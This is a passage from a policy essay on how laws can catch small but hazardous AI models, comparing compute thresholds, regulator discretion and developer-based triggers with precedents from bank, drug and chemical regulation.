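If officials found 30 per cent of hazardous models, recognised the hazard in 50 per cent of those, and stopped 40 per cent of the ones they recognised, they would stop 6 per cent of all hazardous models. These figures are invented for illustration. Hiring enough experts to recognise every hazardous model they found would double the share stopped to 12 per cent. Finding every hazardous model, without the extra experts, would raise it from 6 to 20 per cent.

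Regulators have difficulty finding models even when the developer is famous. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, a European Parliament rapporteur on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face from a company blog post. If the EU can miss an incident involving OpenAI, it will not routinely hear about a dangerous model from a laboratory with four staff.

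The Commission has since opened a complaints tool for the public, another for companies that build on general-purpose models, and a confidential one for whistleblowers. These will probably work best for models that many people use. The Commission's AI Office can also demand documents, and it sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). But it can send requests only to developers it already knows about.

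California's law has a similar gap. It is meant to produce evidence for future policy, but only developers above the compute threshold must report. The state will learn a lot about large models but little about small ones, unless the developers of small models volunteer information or the baseline standards become law.

Recognising a hazardous model takes experts, and there are few of them. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If a careful assessment took two people three months, the whole unit could finish 72 a year if it did nothing else. Assessing ten thousand small models would take about 139 years. Officials would instead need to pick the few dozen models that seemed most likely to be hazardous, which again requires a sign of danger that is quick to check.

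California plans to draw on private expertise by certifying independent verification organisations, and the governor's order gives the state until May 2027 to write the criteria. These organisations could considerably increase the number of assessments, but someone would still have to pay for the work and tell them which small models to assess.

Whether a regulator can act in time depends mostly on how the developer releases the model. If users reach it through the developer's website, an order to restrict access takes effect at once. If the developer has published the weights, copies may be on thousands of computers within days. This seriously limits what a regulator can do about biological models, since very few offer online access that the developer controls.

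Since August, the Commission has been able to demand access to models, require corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). In September, a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in a German news report, Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). A recall could make the developer and the main hosting sites take down published weights, which would stop casual users, but it would do little about people who had already downloaded them or who downloaded them from a site outside Europe. A Californian shutdown order would have the same problem.

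Discretion should therefore work best on small models that a company keeps on its own servers, including the smaller models of large laboratories. If a model is going to be released openly, officials have to find it before publication, which they are unlikely to do unless developers must give notice.

### Vague laws and the limits of delegation

A regulator with enough discretion to cover unforeseen models can cover almost any model, and lawyers object to this on several grounds. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* argues that unclear scope leads some companies to comply with duties they don't have, while others break the law by accident and face punishment. It also costs the public money through more litigation and more expensive enforcement.

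Published criteria and a record of past decisions with reasons make a regulator's discretion easier to predict, since precedents make a standard more like a rule. The EU has published criteria but apparently no decisions on small models, so developers there have only the criteria's seven headings to go on.

American federal law limits how much Congress can delegate to an agency. Until 2024, courts deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. In *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court ended that practice, and an agency's reading now carries weight only as far as it persuades the judge.

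*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* illustrates the change with electric motors. In 2010 the Department of Energy decided that the statutory term "small electric motor" covered motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that motors above 1 horsepower were not small. The department won in 2011 because the court deferred to it. Today the court would decide for itself what "small" means. An agency that tried to call a model with one billion parameters a "frontier model" would face a similar objection, that the model is too small for the term, and would quite likely lose.

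The major questions doctrine may be a greater threat. It requires an agency to have clear authorisation from Congress before deciding something of great economic or political significance, and the Supreme Court named it in a 2022 case about power plants. In the paper's example, an agency has defined frontier models by compute for ten years when a new kind of AI reaches the same abilities with very little compute. If the agency then adds a capability test to cover it, a court could hold that Congress never clearly allowed that, even though discretion over small models would be most useful in almost exactly this case.

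A third doctrine, nondelegation, forbids Congress to give away its lawmaking power. It has little force at present, because Congress only has to supply an "intelligible principle" for the regulator to follow. The Court has struck down statutes on this ground just twice, both times in 1935. But some justices would like to revive the doctrine, and a statute giving a regulator very broad power over a major industry would be an obvious target.

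Congress can address all three doctrines by drafting clearly. It could state that an agency may designate a model of any size, name the harms that justify designation, and list the evidence the agency must consider. The difficulty is deciding how broad the agency's power should be. If the agency can change only a compute figure, it can't respond to hazards unrelated to compute, but letting it cover any "risky" model invites a constitutional challenge. These doctrines concern Congress and federal agencies, so they wouldn't directly stop the California legislature from reviving the Attorney General's power.

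Even when an agency has clear authority, using it can be slow. Changing a federal regulation usually requires public notice and comment, and a White House review can add several months. Agencies can skip some steps for good cause, as the Commerce Department did in October 2023 when it waived a 30-day wait for a rule on chip exports to China. Congress can also shorten the process or set a deadline. Designating a single model could be quicker, since agencies can usually decide individual cases without writing a regulation.

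### Capture, unequal treatment and investment

The political objection to discretion is that companies will try to influence whoever holds it. Ziosi notes that frontier companies hold much of the relevant expertise, so officials depend on them for information. Regulators and companies also recruit from the same small pool. Of the people who worked on the Carnegie report, one has since moved to California's Office of Emergency Services, one to Anthropic and one to OpenAI. An official who decides whether to designate a company's model may well have former or future colleagues there, though these moves don't show that anyone is biased.

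Lobbying can weaken rules too. Opposition from business groups helped to narrow SB 53 before any official had discretion for them to influence. But outsiders can see what the legislature removed by comparing the bill's July and September texts, whereas an official who quietly decides not to designate a model leaves no such record. A law could partly fix this by requiring officials to publish their reasons whenever they decline to act on an expert panel's alert.

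Discretion may also lead officials to treat similar models differently. They might designate a model because its developer is foreign or has criticised the government, or just because they had read about it. People suspect bank and drug regulators of the same thing. The usual safeguard is to publish a list of designated models with the reasons for each, so that a developer can point to a similar model that officials left alone. This works only if officials keep the list up to date.

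The effect on investment depends on what designation leads to. A start-up that spends $33 million on a training run might face a 2 per cent chance of designation. If designation means $10 million of duties, the expected cost is $200,000, or 0.6 per cent of the training budget, which would deter few investors. If it means withdrawing the model and losing the $33 million, the expected cost is $660,000, or 2 per cent. That average is still modest, but the start-up has only one model to lose, and its investors cannot know whether the chance of designation is 2 per cent or 20 per cent.

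Deadlines and a quick appeal would reduce that fear. Article 52 gives developers two weeks to report a model but sets no time limit for the Commission to decide on a designation, and a start-up could run out of money during the six-month wait for reassessment. But if an appeal suspended the decision, the developer of a hazardous model could publish the weights while it waited for a hearing. A law could instead let officials halt a release immediately, but require them to justify the halt within, say, 30 days or lift it. A hazardous model would then stay on its developer's servers while experts examined it, and the developer of a harmless model would lose a month at most.

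## What happened when other laws faced the same choice?

Regulators of banks, drugs and chemicals have all had to deal with dangerous things that were too small or too new for the law's main test to cover. They have used thresholds, standards and designation, and have sometimes switched from one to another after a failure.

### Silicon Valley Bank

The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, began with a simple rule. Every bank holding company with more than $50 billion of assets was automatically subject to stricter regulation, as the Congressional Research Service's *Enhanced Prudential Regulation of Large Banks* explains. In 2018 Congress raised the automatic threshold to $250 billion, exempted banks with less than $100 billion, and let the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, decide which of the stricter requirements to apply to banks in between.

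Much like the EU's AI Act, this arrangement sets a threshold at the top and gives officials discretion below it. In 2019 the Fed used that discretion to write another rule, which sorted large banks into four categories based on total assets and measures such as foreign business and reliance on short-term funding.

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups and their investors, tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. It crossed $100 billion in assets in June 2021 and entered the lightest of the four categories. The bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 8 March 2023 it announced a $1.8 billion loss. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and California closed the bank on 10 March. It had about $212 billion in assets, which was below the $250 billion threshold at which stricter rules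 applied automatically.

Officials then protected deposits above the usual $250,000 insurance limit, which covered only a small part of the bank's deposits. They evidently thought the failure could spread, although the bank was below the size at which Congress presumed a bank needed the stricter rules.

The Federal Reserve compared the requirements that applied to the bank with those it would have faced without the 2018 law and the rule changes that followed:

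| Requirement | Rules in March 2023 | Without the changes |
|---|---|---|
| First stress test run by the Fed | 2024 | 2020 |
| Internal tests of whether cash would last through a crisis | Quarterly | Monthly |
| Enough liquid assets for 30 days of heavy withdrawals | Not required | Required; the bank had 91 per cent of the amount in December 2022 |
| Paper losses on securities available for sale | Bank could leave them out of its capital | Counted, cutting its main capital ratio from 12.1 to 10.4 per cent |

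The old liquidity rule in the third row would have applied to Silicon Valley Bank only because it had a second criterion. It covered banks with at least $250 billion of assets *or* at least $10 billion of foreign exposure, and the bank had passed the foreign exposure threshold in 2020. An asset threshold of $250 billion alone would have missed it. This is evidence for adding a second measure to a size threshold, though the bank might have kept its foreign exposure below $10 billion if the old rule had still been in force.

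The duties that a threshold triggers also matter. A weaker version of the liquidity test, set at 70 per cent of the full requirement, would have applied to the bank in late 2023. The bank would have passed it in every month of the preceding year for which the Fed made the calculation.

It's less clear that the old, stricter rules would have saved the bank. By the end of February 2023 it was about $14 billion short of the full liquidity requirement. Depositors withdrew almost three times that much on 9 March, and managers expected to lose another $100 billion the next day. An extra $14 billion would have covered about a tenth of the total. The old rules might still have helped by making managers deal with the problem before depositors had a reason to run. The Federal Reserve concedes that higher requirements may not have prevented the failure.

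### Officials who saw the problem and waited

Regulators had almost five years to use their discretion to compensate for the higher threshold, and they didn't. The Federal Reserve's own review, published in April 2023, identified four causes of the bank's failure. The bank's board and managers failed to manage its risks. Supervisors did not appreciate how vulnerable the bank was as it grew. When they found problems, they did not make the bank fix them quickly enough. And the policy changes after 2018 had lowered requirements, made the rules more complicated and encouraged supervisors to be less assertive.

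The failure of Silicon Valley Bank suggests that official judgement may not correct a bad threshold. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Supervisors spent more than seven months preparing an enforcement agreement, and the bank failed before they delivered it. Scheduled hours of supervision had fallen by over 40 per cent between 2017 and 2020, while the bank was growing fast. The Fed had also raised the size threshold for supervision by its large-bank team from $50 billion to $100 billion, which by its own estimate delayed closer attention by at least three years.

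Supervisors also commonly judged smaller banks' funding by "core deposits" as a share of assets. This measure made Silicon Valley Bank's funding look stable because it counted large uninsured deposits that customers could withdraw within hours. Similarly, a small AI model trained on unusual data might differ from other models of its size in ways that the standard measure doesn't show.

Critics mostly dispute the fourth cause. American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed*, a 2023 commentary, accepts that managers and supervisors failed but blames inflation and the Fed's interest-rate rises rather than the 2018 law. In *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures*, the Fed has since described its own earlier review as rushed and limited in scope, and announced a new one by an outside firm, Starling.

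Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, presented the first findings of Starling's review in September 2026. According to Once (2026), in *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act*, Bowman said that staff knew or should have known about the weaknesses by March 2022, and that the 2018 changes did not cause their delay. Starling blamed confusion about who could decide and a culture in which examiners felt safer doing nothing than risking a mistake. Senator Elizabeth Warren called the review an attempt to rewrite history to justify more deregulation. The Fed has not released the full report, and according to Campbell (2026), in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*, the preliminary version mainly reassesses three earlier government reviews. Appel (2026), in *The Fed should finally admit that deregulatory tailoring failed*, still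 holds the Fed's board responsible.

The two reviews contradict each other less than the politicians do. Bowman's statement is about why supervisors were slow, so it doesn't affect the 2023 calculation that the bank faced weaker liquidity and capital requirements, which anyone can check against the rules. The 2023 review's account of the delay relied partly on interviews in which staff described pressure to collect more evidence before acting, and the review acknowledged that the effect of this pressure was hard to judge. Outsiders can't tell which explanation of the delay is better without Starling's full report.

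The points on which the reviews agree matter more for an AI law. Officials knew where the bank was, had a legal right to examine it and recognised many of its faults, but they still acted too late. An AI regulator would be at a further disadvantage because it would first have to discover that a small model existed. It would be easy to copy one of the Fed's remedies, which requires examiners to report every month on matters where they were unsure whether to act. This lets somebody more senior see when examiners have decided to do nothing.

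Two differences between banks and AI models make bank regulators' job easier. First, a bank grows over years and reports its assets regularly, so supervisors could see well in advance that Silicon Valley Bank was approaching the asset threshold, while a developer can train and publish a small model in weeks. Second, size itself makes a bank more dangerous, because a larger bank owes more money to more people. The compute used to train a model does no harm by itself, so a compute threshold is probably a worse guide to danger than an asset threshold.

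### MetLife's escape from designation

Dodd-Frank used a different trigger for large financial firms that weren't banks. It created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of senior regulators, and let it designate firms whose distress could threaten the whole financial system. Under its published guidance, the council would first apply a numerical filter, including a minimum of $50 billion in assets, and then study the remaining firms more closely.

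The council designated MetLife, an insurance company, in December 2014, and MetLife sued the next month. Judge Rosemary Collyer cancelled the designation in March 2016. Courthouse News Service reports that she did so because the council had departed from its own published standards and had refused to consider what designation would cost the company. In one departure, the council assumed MetLife was in financial trouble and studied the consequences, although its guidance had suggested it would consider how vulnerable the company was to such trouble.

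Business Insurance (2016) notes that the council had also designated the insurers AIG and Prudential, and that only MetLife went to court. The government appealed but settled in January 2018, according to Wikipedia's *MetLife Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*. By October of that year the council had released every other non-bank firm it had designated under this power, so the power was still law but no firm was subject to it. Most of those releases followed changes in the companies or in the government, so MetLife's victory doesn't explain them all.

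An American AI regulator could easily make the council's mistake. Nobody can estimate the chance of a rare, catastrophic misuse well, so the regulator may simply assume that somebody misuses the model and ask how bad the result would be. A court might accept that approach if the statute clearly allowed it, but the regulator could lose the case if it had published guidance promising to assess likelihood. A regulator that publishes criteria to make its decisions predictable also gives developers grounds to sue if it doesn't follow them.

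The lawsuit took about 14 months to reach a judgment. At the recent pace of AI progress, a regulator in a case that long would still be defending its decision about a model long after that model had become ordinary.

The comparison with MetLife is limited because MetLife could afford a long lawsuit against the government, and a university laboratory or start-up usually can't. Designations of small models would therefore face fewer court challenges, and wrong ones would stand more often. The council was also looking for very large companies outside the banking rules, so its record is little evidence of whether officials can find small models.

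### Chemists who changed the molecule

American drug law is a closer parallel to regulating small AI models, because it has to deal with people who redesign a product to avoid a list. The Controlled Substances Act sorts drugs into five lists, called schedules, with the tightest controls on Schedule I. These lists are rules, and underground chemists found they could slightly alter a listed drug and sell a substance that was just as strong but legal.

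Congress chose a standard in the Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act of 1986. The Act covers substances "substantially similar" to those on the federal drug lists, in the words of Justice Thomas's opinion in *McFadden v. United States* (2015). If such a substance is intended for human consumption, the law treats it like a Schedule I drug. Nobody has to name the chemical in advance, so in principle the law covers drugs that don't exist yet.

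The US Federal Analogue Act, which covers drugs "substantially similar" to controlled ones, has been hard to use. Chemists have no agreed measure of how similar two molecules are, and prosecution and defense experts often disagree. In *United States v. Forbes* (1992), a federal judge in Colorado dismissed charges over the drug AET because the law was too vague to tell the defendants that it was covered. The government then added AET to the list of controlled drugs by name. The Act applies only to substances intended for human consumption, so sellers have also tried to avoid it by labelling their products as bath salts or incense.

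Precedents help less here than in most areas of law. The jury decides whether a substance is an analogue as a question of fact, so a conviction over one chemical doesn't settle the matter for the next defendant who sells it. Kaplow expects a standard to become more like a rule as cases accumulate, but under the analogue law prosecutors may have to prove the same similarity in each new case. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) considers the law less effective in practice than listing a substance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025).

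*McFadden* added another difficulty, which was proving what the seller knew. Stephen McFadden had sold "bath salts" containing stimulants that weren't yet on the federal lists, and the Supreme Court had to decide what a seller must know to be guilty. Willamette Law Online's *McFadden v. United States* (2015) gives the two ways prosecutors can prove this knowledge. They can show that the defendant knew the law controlled the substance, even if he didn't know which substance it was, or that he knew the features that made it an analogue, even if he didn't know about the law. JURIST's *Supreme Court rules prosecutors must prove dealers knew synthetic drugs were illegal* (2015) observes that this could make convictions for modified drugs harder to get.

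The knowledge requirement also makes a vague law fairer by protecting people who didn't know they were doing anything wrong, and the Court gave this as a reason the statute wasn't too vague. An AI law that punished developers for releasing models that "pose serious risk" might need a similar protection. But a drug dealer usually knows what a product does, because customers buy it for its effects. The developer of a protein model may not know what it can do, and can stay ignorant by not testing it. A knowledge requirement would then protect the developers who tested least, unless the law also required testing.

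### Back to a rule for fentanyl

Fentanyl, a powerful synthetic opioid with legitimate medical uses, has thousands of possible chemical relatives. Listing them one at a time would have taken far too long, and the analogue law had the problems just described. So in February 2018 the DEA temporarily placed a whole class of "fentanyl-related substances" in Schedule I, including those nobody had ever made.

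Congress' *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025) defines the class of fentanyl-related substances by chemical structure. A substance belongs if it differs from fentanyl by one or more of five listed kinds of modification, such as replacing a particular ring of atoms with another ring, or attaching any of a stated set of chemical groups. A chemist can check a planned molecule against the definition on paper. The Attorney General may publish a list of substances in the class, but a substance that fits the definition is controlled even if it isn't on the list.

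The temporary order was supposed to last two years. Congress extended it repeatedly and made the listing permanent in July 2025, more than seven years after the order began. The DEA apparently couldn't do this itself. Unlike Congress, it needs evidence about a drug's effects and potential for abuse before it can list the drug permanently, and no such evidence exists for many of the thousands of substances in the class.

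The Congressional Research Service reports that the class, like many rules, may be both overinclusive and underinclusive. Some of its members could be inactive, and it leaves out dangerous opioids that aren't related to fentanyl or that use a modification the drafters didn't list. A 2019 bill would instead have defined a class by effect, the equivalent of a capability trigger, covering drugs that activate the receptor through which morphine and fentanyl work. That definition would have caught unrelated opioids too, but someone would have had to test a new molecule to know whether the law covered it, and Congress chose the definition that people can apply without a test.

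Congress also made false alarms less disruptive for scientists. Researchers registered to study Schedule I or II drugs can begin some kinds of work on another Schedule I drug 30 days after notifying the government. If the government adds a drug to Schedule I while a registered Schedule I researcher is studying it, the work can continue while a new application is pending. But the 2025 law has no quick way to remove a substance from Schedule I if it turns out to be harmless. Several other bills would have provided one.

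AI lawmakers could borrow the idea of defining a class by descent from a known danger. If officials had established that one biological model was hazardous, a law could also cover every model made by fine-tuning or distilling it, without testing each one. This would handle large numbers of easily made variants much better than individual designation. Someone with both sets of weights can usually recognise a fine-tuned copy because it stays close to the original. Distilled models are harder to trace. Any chemist with the right instrument can determine a molecule's structure, but inspecting a student model's weights may not reveal which model it was distilled from.

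The fentanyl class also depends on a parent drug whose dangers were already known. Decades of medical use and many thousands of deaths had shown what fentanyl could do, and new related drugs soon turned up in overdose victims and police seizures. Nobody wants to learn which biological models are hazardous from the harm they cause. False alarms also have different consequences. In drug law, a false alarm can send someone to prison for selling an inactive powder, while for an AI developer it mostly means paperwork and testing. Lawmakers can therefore reasonably tolerate more false alarms in an AI class than in a criminal one, provided that the duties stay light.

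### Chemicals by the tonne

The EU's main chemicals law, REACH (Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006), took effect in 2007 and combines a quantity rule with a separate route for the most dangerous substances. With some exemptions, a company must register any substance it makes or imports in quantities of at least one tonne a year. The company must provide more safety information as the tonnage rises.

| Tonnes a year, per company | Main duties |
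|---|---|
| Under 1 | No registration |
| 1 to 10 | Basic data, with less required for many older substances that show no sign of hazard |
| 10 to 100 | More tests and a chemical safety assessment |
| 100 to 1,000 | Longer and more expensive studies |
| Over 1,000 | The fullest set of data |

Companies registering older substances in the lowest band could supply only physical and chemical data unless there were signs of danger. A computer model's prediction from the molecule's structure, for example that the substance might cause cancer, could count as such a sign. The rule therefore used a cheap screen to decide which small cases needed expensive tests. This works because toxicologists can compare a chemical with data on thousands of others, but nobody has a comparable record for protein-design models.

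The original deadlines also depended on how hazardous a substance was. Companies had until 2010 to register older substances if they made at least 1,000 tonnes, and until 2018 for most of those between 1 and 100 tonnes. But they had to register known carcinogens by 2010 if they made at least one tonne.

The separate route has no minimum tonnage. Officials can identify a "substance of very high concern" if it causes cancer, genetic mutations or harm to reproduction, or if it persists in the environment and builds up in living things. They can also identify substances that give rise to an "equivalent level of concern", which they judge case by case. These substances go on a candidate list, and the European Commission can then move them to a second list. After a set date, companies need permission for each use of a substance on the second list, even if they use only a few kilograms. Scientific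 research is exempt.

REACH uses a rule for the many ordinary chemicals and something closer to a standard for the few very dangerous ones. The second route is slow. The candidate list grew from 15 substances in October 2008 to about 250 by the end of 2025, or roughly 14 a year. The first six moved to the second list in February 2011, and the earliest ban on using one without permission took effect in August 2014, almost six years after the first candidate list. Six years may be tolerable for a chemical that industry has used for decades, but a small AI model could spread and become obsolete in that time.

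REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, is the best precedent for covering small but hazardous models, because it can restrict a hazardous chemical regardless of how much is produced. But officials apply it to known hazards that laboratories can measure by agreed methods, and experts have no agreed test for the most worrying biological AI models. Withdrawing permission to make a chemical also stops the company from adding to the supply, whereas withdrawing a published model leaves every existing copy as useful as before.

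The nearest AI equivalent to a chemical's tonnage is the number of people who use a model, since more tonnes generally mean that more people come into contact with the chemical. Training compute corresponds less closely, because a model that took little compute to train can have millions of users. Officials already consider the number of users when they designate a model under the EU's AI Act.

### French firms with 49 employees

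Any fixed threshold gives people a reason to stay on the cheaper side of it. The best-known measurement of this effect concerns French labour law, which imposes many duties on firms once they have 50 employees, including setting up a works council and preparing a formal plan before large redundancies. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), the economists Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen used data on French firms from 1995 to 2007 to estimate the cost of these duties.

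Normally the number of firms falls smoothly as firm size increases, so there should be slightly fewer firms with 50 employees than with 49. In France, firms clustered just below 50 employees, and the number dropped sharply at 50. Garicano and colleagues built a model in which better managers run larger firms, and worked out how expensive the duties would have to be to produce both the cluster below 50 and the shortage above it. They found that the duties were equivalent to a 2.3 per cent tax on labour, and that the total welfare loss was 3.4 per cent of GDP if wages couldn't fully adjust, or 1.3 per cent if they could.

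Most of that loss would not carry over to an AI law, because it depends on how many workers French firms employ and how wages respond, and compute thresholds affect far fewer companies. But training runs would probably still cluster just below the threshold, since a developer planning one slightly above 10²⁶ operations has an obvious reason to stay under it.

Staying below the threshold is also easier for an AI developer than for a French firm. A firm that would like 60 employees has to give up 11 of them, and what they would have produced, to stay at 49. Because firms usually want to grow, it gives up more each year it stays below the threshold. A developer that would like to use 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations has to give up a sixth of its compute. If better methods halve the compute needed every nine months, it could wait less than three months, get the same performance from 10²⁶ operations, and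 spend less. As Dean Ball argued, developers want to cut their compute anyway.

This makes avoidance hard to prove. French firms had little reason other than the law to stop at 49 employees, so the cluster of firms at that size was good evidence of avoidance, although some may simply have under-reported their staff. A developer whose model used 9 × 10²⁵ operations can say it was saving money, and that may be true. Economists also found the French pattern in data on a whole population of firms, whereas so few models come close to 10²⁶ operations each year that a similar cluster might contain only three or four, which could easily be chance.

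## Can the three kinds of trigger be combined to catch small models?

A developer can avoid a threshold by training a model just below it. One reason to combine triggers is that several tests measuring different things are harder to avoid. But combining them can also make the law narrower if the statute joins the tests with "and" rather than "or".

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* illustrates the difference with two versions of California's vetoed Senate Bill 1047. The May 2024 draft joined its compute threshold to a performance test with "or", so the test could bring in models below the threshold. The final version used "and" to add a minimum training cost, which could only exclude models that met the threshold. American laws now in force mostly use "and", and none of their added conditions helps to catch small models.

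Both ways of joining tests have a price. Suppose a law joins three tests with "or", and each wrongly flags 2 per cent of harmless models, independently of the others. Together they flag

1 − 0.98³ = 5.9 per cent

or almost 600 false alarms among ten thousand harmless models. Now suppose a law covers a model only if a filter flags it and an evaluation then confirms the danger. If the filter flags 60 per cent of hazardous models and the evaluation recognises 80 per cent of those, the law covers only 48 per cent of them. It therefore makes sense to use "or" at a cheap first stage, so that few hazardous models escape, and "and" at an expensive second stage, so that harmless ones can leave.

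### A filter, then a test

The simplest combination uses compute as a first filter, as Heim and Koessler propose, and applies the full duties only if a test then finds a dangerous ability. This exempts large models that the test finds harmless, but it can't catch dangerous small models because they fall below the compute threshold and are never tested.

A rebuttable presumption, like the EU's, requires the developer to show that its model doesn't pose the presumed risk. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) make this process difficult to abuse. A developer can argue its case before training ends, using forecasts of benchmark scores, but its duties continue while officials consider the argument. It can't rebut the presumption by promising safeguards, since the model still poses the risk that the safeguards are meant to control.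 If the Commission accepts the argument, the developer must notify it again when the facts change substantially. Rebuttal is therefore a fairly safe way to correct false alarms, but it can't catch small models, because the presumption doesn't apply below the threshold.

Separate thresholds by domain, such as a lower one for biological models, do catch small models that a general threshold would miss, but only in domains that lawmakers have thought of. Some models will fit two categories, and the easiest solution is to apply the lower threshold, so that a developer can't avoid the biological threshold by making its model chat as well.

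### Models made from other models

A derived-model clause covers a model because of what its developer made it from. New York's original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act had one for distilled models, but it covered less than that description suggests.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) counted a distilled model as a frontier model if the larger model it learned from had used more than 10²⁶ operations, at a compute cost above $100 million. The distilled model also had to have "similar or equivalent capabilities", and its own compute had to have cost more than $5 million. At the chip price assumed earlier, $5 million buys about 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations, so the clause would not have covered a distilled model trained with 10²⁴.

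The act's duties also applied only to a "large developer", meaning one that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models. A start-up that spent $6 million distilling another company's model would have made a frontier model but had no duties under the act. In practice, the clause would have covered small models from large laboratories. That would still have been useful, since some of the most capable models below 10²⁶ come from those laboratories.

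Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The March 2026 amendments aligned it with California's law and removed the distillation clause. The phrase "similar or equivalent capabilities" was vague, and it is hard to say whether it would have covered a small model that matched its teacher only at hacking. But the legislature could have made it more precise by naming the capabilities that mattered.

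If a company modifies somebody else's general-purpose model with more than a third of the compute used to train the original, the European Commission treats the company as the new model's provider, with a provider's legal duties. If the original posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too. The Commission set the threshold as a fraction because the same change takes more compute on a larger model.

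For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, the one-third threshold is 10²⁶. That is ten times the amount at which the law presumes that a model trained from scratch poses systemic risk. Fine-tuning typically uses about 1 per cent of the original compute. The Commission accepts that few modifications may meet the test at present and calls the test forward-looking. If a company can neither find out nor estimate a systemic-risk model's training compute, the threshold is instead a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. A company that knows less about the model it is modifying may therefore face a much stricter rule.

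The guidelines are stricter about a developer's own later versions. Anything the developer builds on its large training run always counts as the same model. This rule probably covers a fine-tuned or compressed version of a covered model. It is less clear whether the rule covers a distilled model that the developer trained from scratch on the covered model's outputs.

If an outside company distils a student model from publicly available text, even the compute used to generate that text doesn't count towards the student's total. A student trained with 10²⁴ operations on published outputs would therefore stay well below the European threshold.

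Setting the fraction much lower than a third would catch more hazardous variants, but also nearly every hobbyist's adaptation of an open model. A clause based on the fentanyl law, limited to descendants of known hazardous models, would spare most hobbyists, but officials would first have to find the hazardous parent model.

### Covering the developer instead

Dean Ball argued against compute thresholds on economic grounds in 2024. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), which he wrote with Ketan Ramakrishnan, proposes an alternative in which the law covers large AI companies instead of particular models. Its sample trigger applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one.

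Once a company is covered, the law can regulate everything it does, including developing small models. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a much smaller version of its o1 model that outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding. Training it almost certainly took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so a compute threshold at that level would have missed it. A spending trigger would have covered o1-mini because it would have covered OpenAI.

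The approach also covers dangers that don't come from any single model. In one of the paper's examples, a company has a powerful agent with no dangerous knowledge of biology and a weaker model that has such knowledge. The two could be dangerous together even if neither looks alarming alone. A thief might also steal a company's secret training method and use it to build a powerful model elsewhere. A law about the company's models wouldn't address that risk.

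A spending trigger should need less updating, because companies' budgets change more slowly than their models do and are easier for legislators to follow. Regulators also don't have to decide when a modified model becomes a new one, since they can ask the company for regular reports on whatever it is training or using. Companies might try to split their spending among subsidiaries, but courts already have ways to treat related firms as one. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such tricks to be obvious because there are so few companies at the frontier.

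Developer-based coverage does not directly address a hazardous model from a small laboratory or a university. At the chip price assumed earlier, a biological model trained with 2 × 10²³ operations costs about $660,000 to train, roughly 1/1,500 of the sample trigger. Lowering the trigger far enough to cover its developer would also cover many start-ups and research groups.

Ball and Ramakrishnan write that they do not have "any very good answer" if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier. A second set of rules for developers might work if only a manageable number of firms could make such models, but they doubt the number would stay manageable for long. Strict limits on owning or using powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international cooperation. Ball and Ramakrishnan would invest heavily in making critical infrastructure harder to attack,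 partly by using frontier models for defence. That would help against hacking, but much less against a new biological virus.

Other critics of compute thresholds want laws to depend on how people use a model. Tech Policy Press' *Why Context, Not Compute, Is the Key to AI Governance* argues that small models in sensitive settings can do as much harm as large general-purpose ones, or more. That is a good reason to regulate a small model that helps a hospital choose treatments, because the hospital can follow the law. Rules based on use are less useful against somebody who wants to make a pathogen, because that person would ignore requirements such as filing an impact assessment.

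### Principles first, rules later

A legislature that doesn't yet know what to require can begin with a standard and make it more precise later. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends this for the duties of frontier companies. A principle might be that frontier systems should be safe and secure, while a rule might specify the protocol for testing them. Under its proposal, governments would start mostly with principles, closely oversee how companies apply them, and urgently hire people who understand the technology. The requirements would probably become more like rules as knowledge grew.

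Kaplow's objection to this sequence was that officials learn little from a few disputes. Schuett and colleagues' proposal partly avoids this problem because regulators would monitor companies continuously instead of waiting for cases to reach court.

The proposal depends on seven assumptions. Risks are poorly understood and changing quickly, and many safety practices are new. Companies are best placed to improve those practices, but their incentives differ from the public interest. Regulators have limited expertise and information, but they can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. Frontier developers can cope with uncertainty about what the law requires. According to the paper, a more rules-heavy approach might be better if these assumptions are wrong.

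Most of these arguments hold for small hazardous models too, but the last one doesn't. A company with a legal department can work out what "safe and secure" means and discuss it with officials, but a university group with a $33,000 training budget can't. It would be better to give small developers a clear rule from the start about who must register or submit a model for testing, and to let experts decide the vaguer question of what makes a model dangerous.

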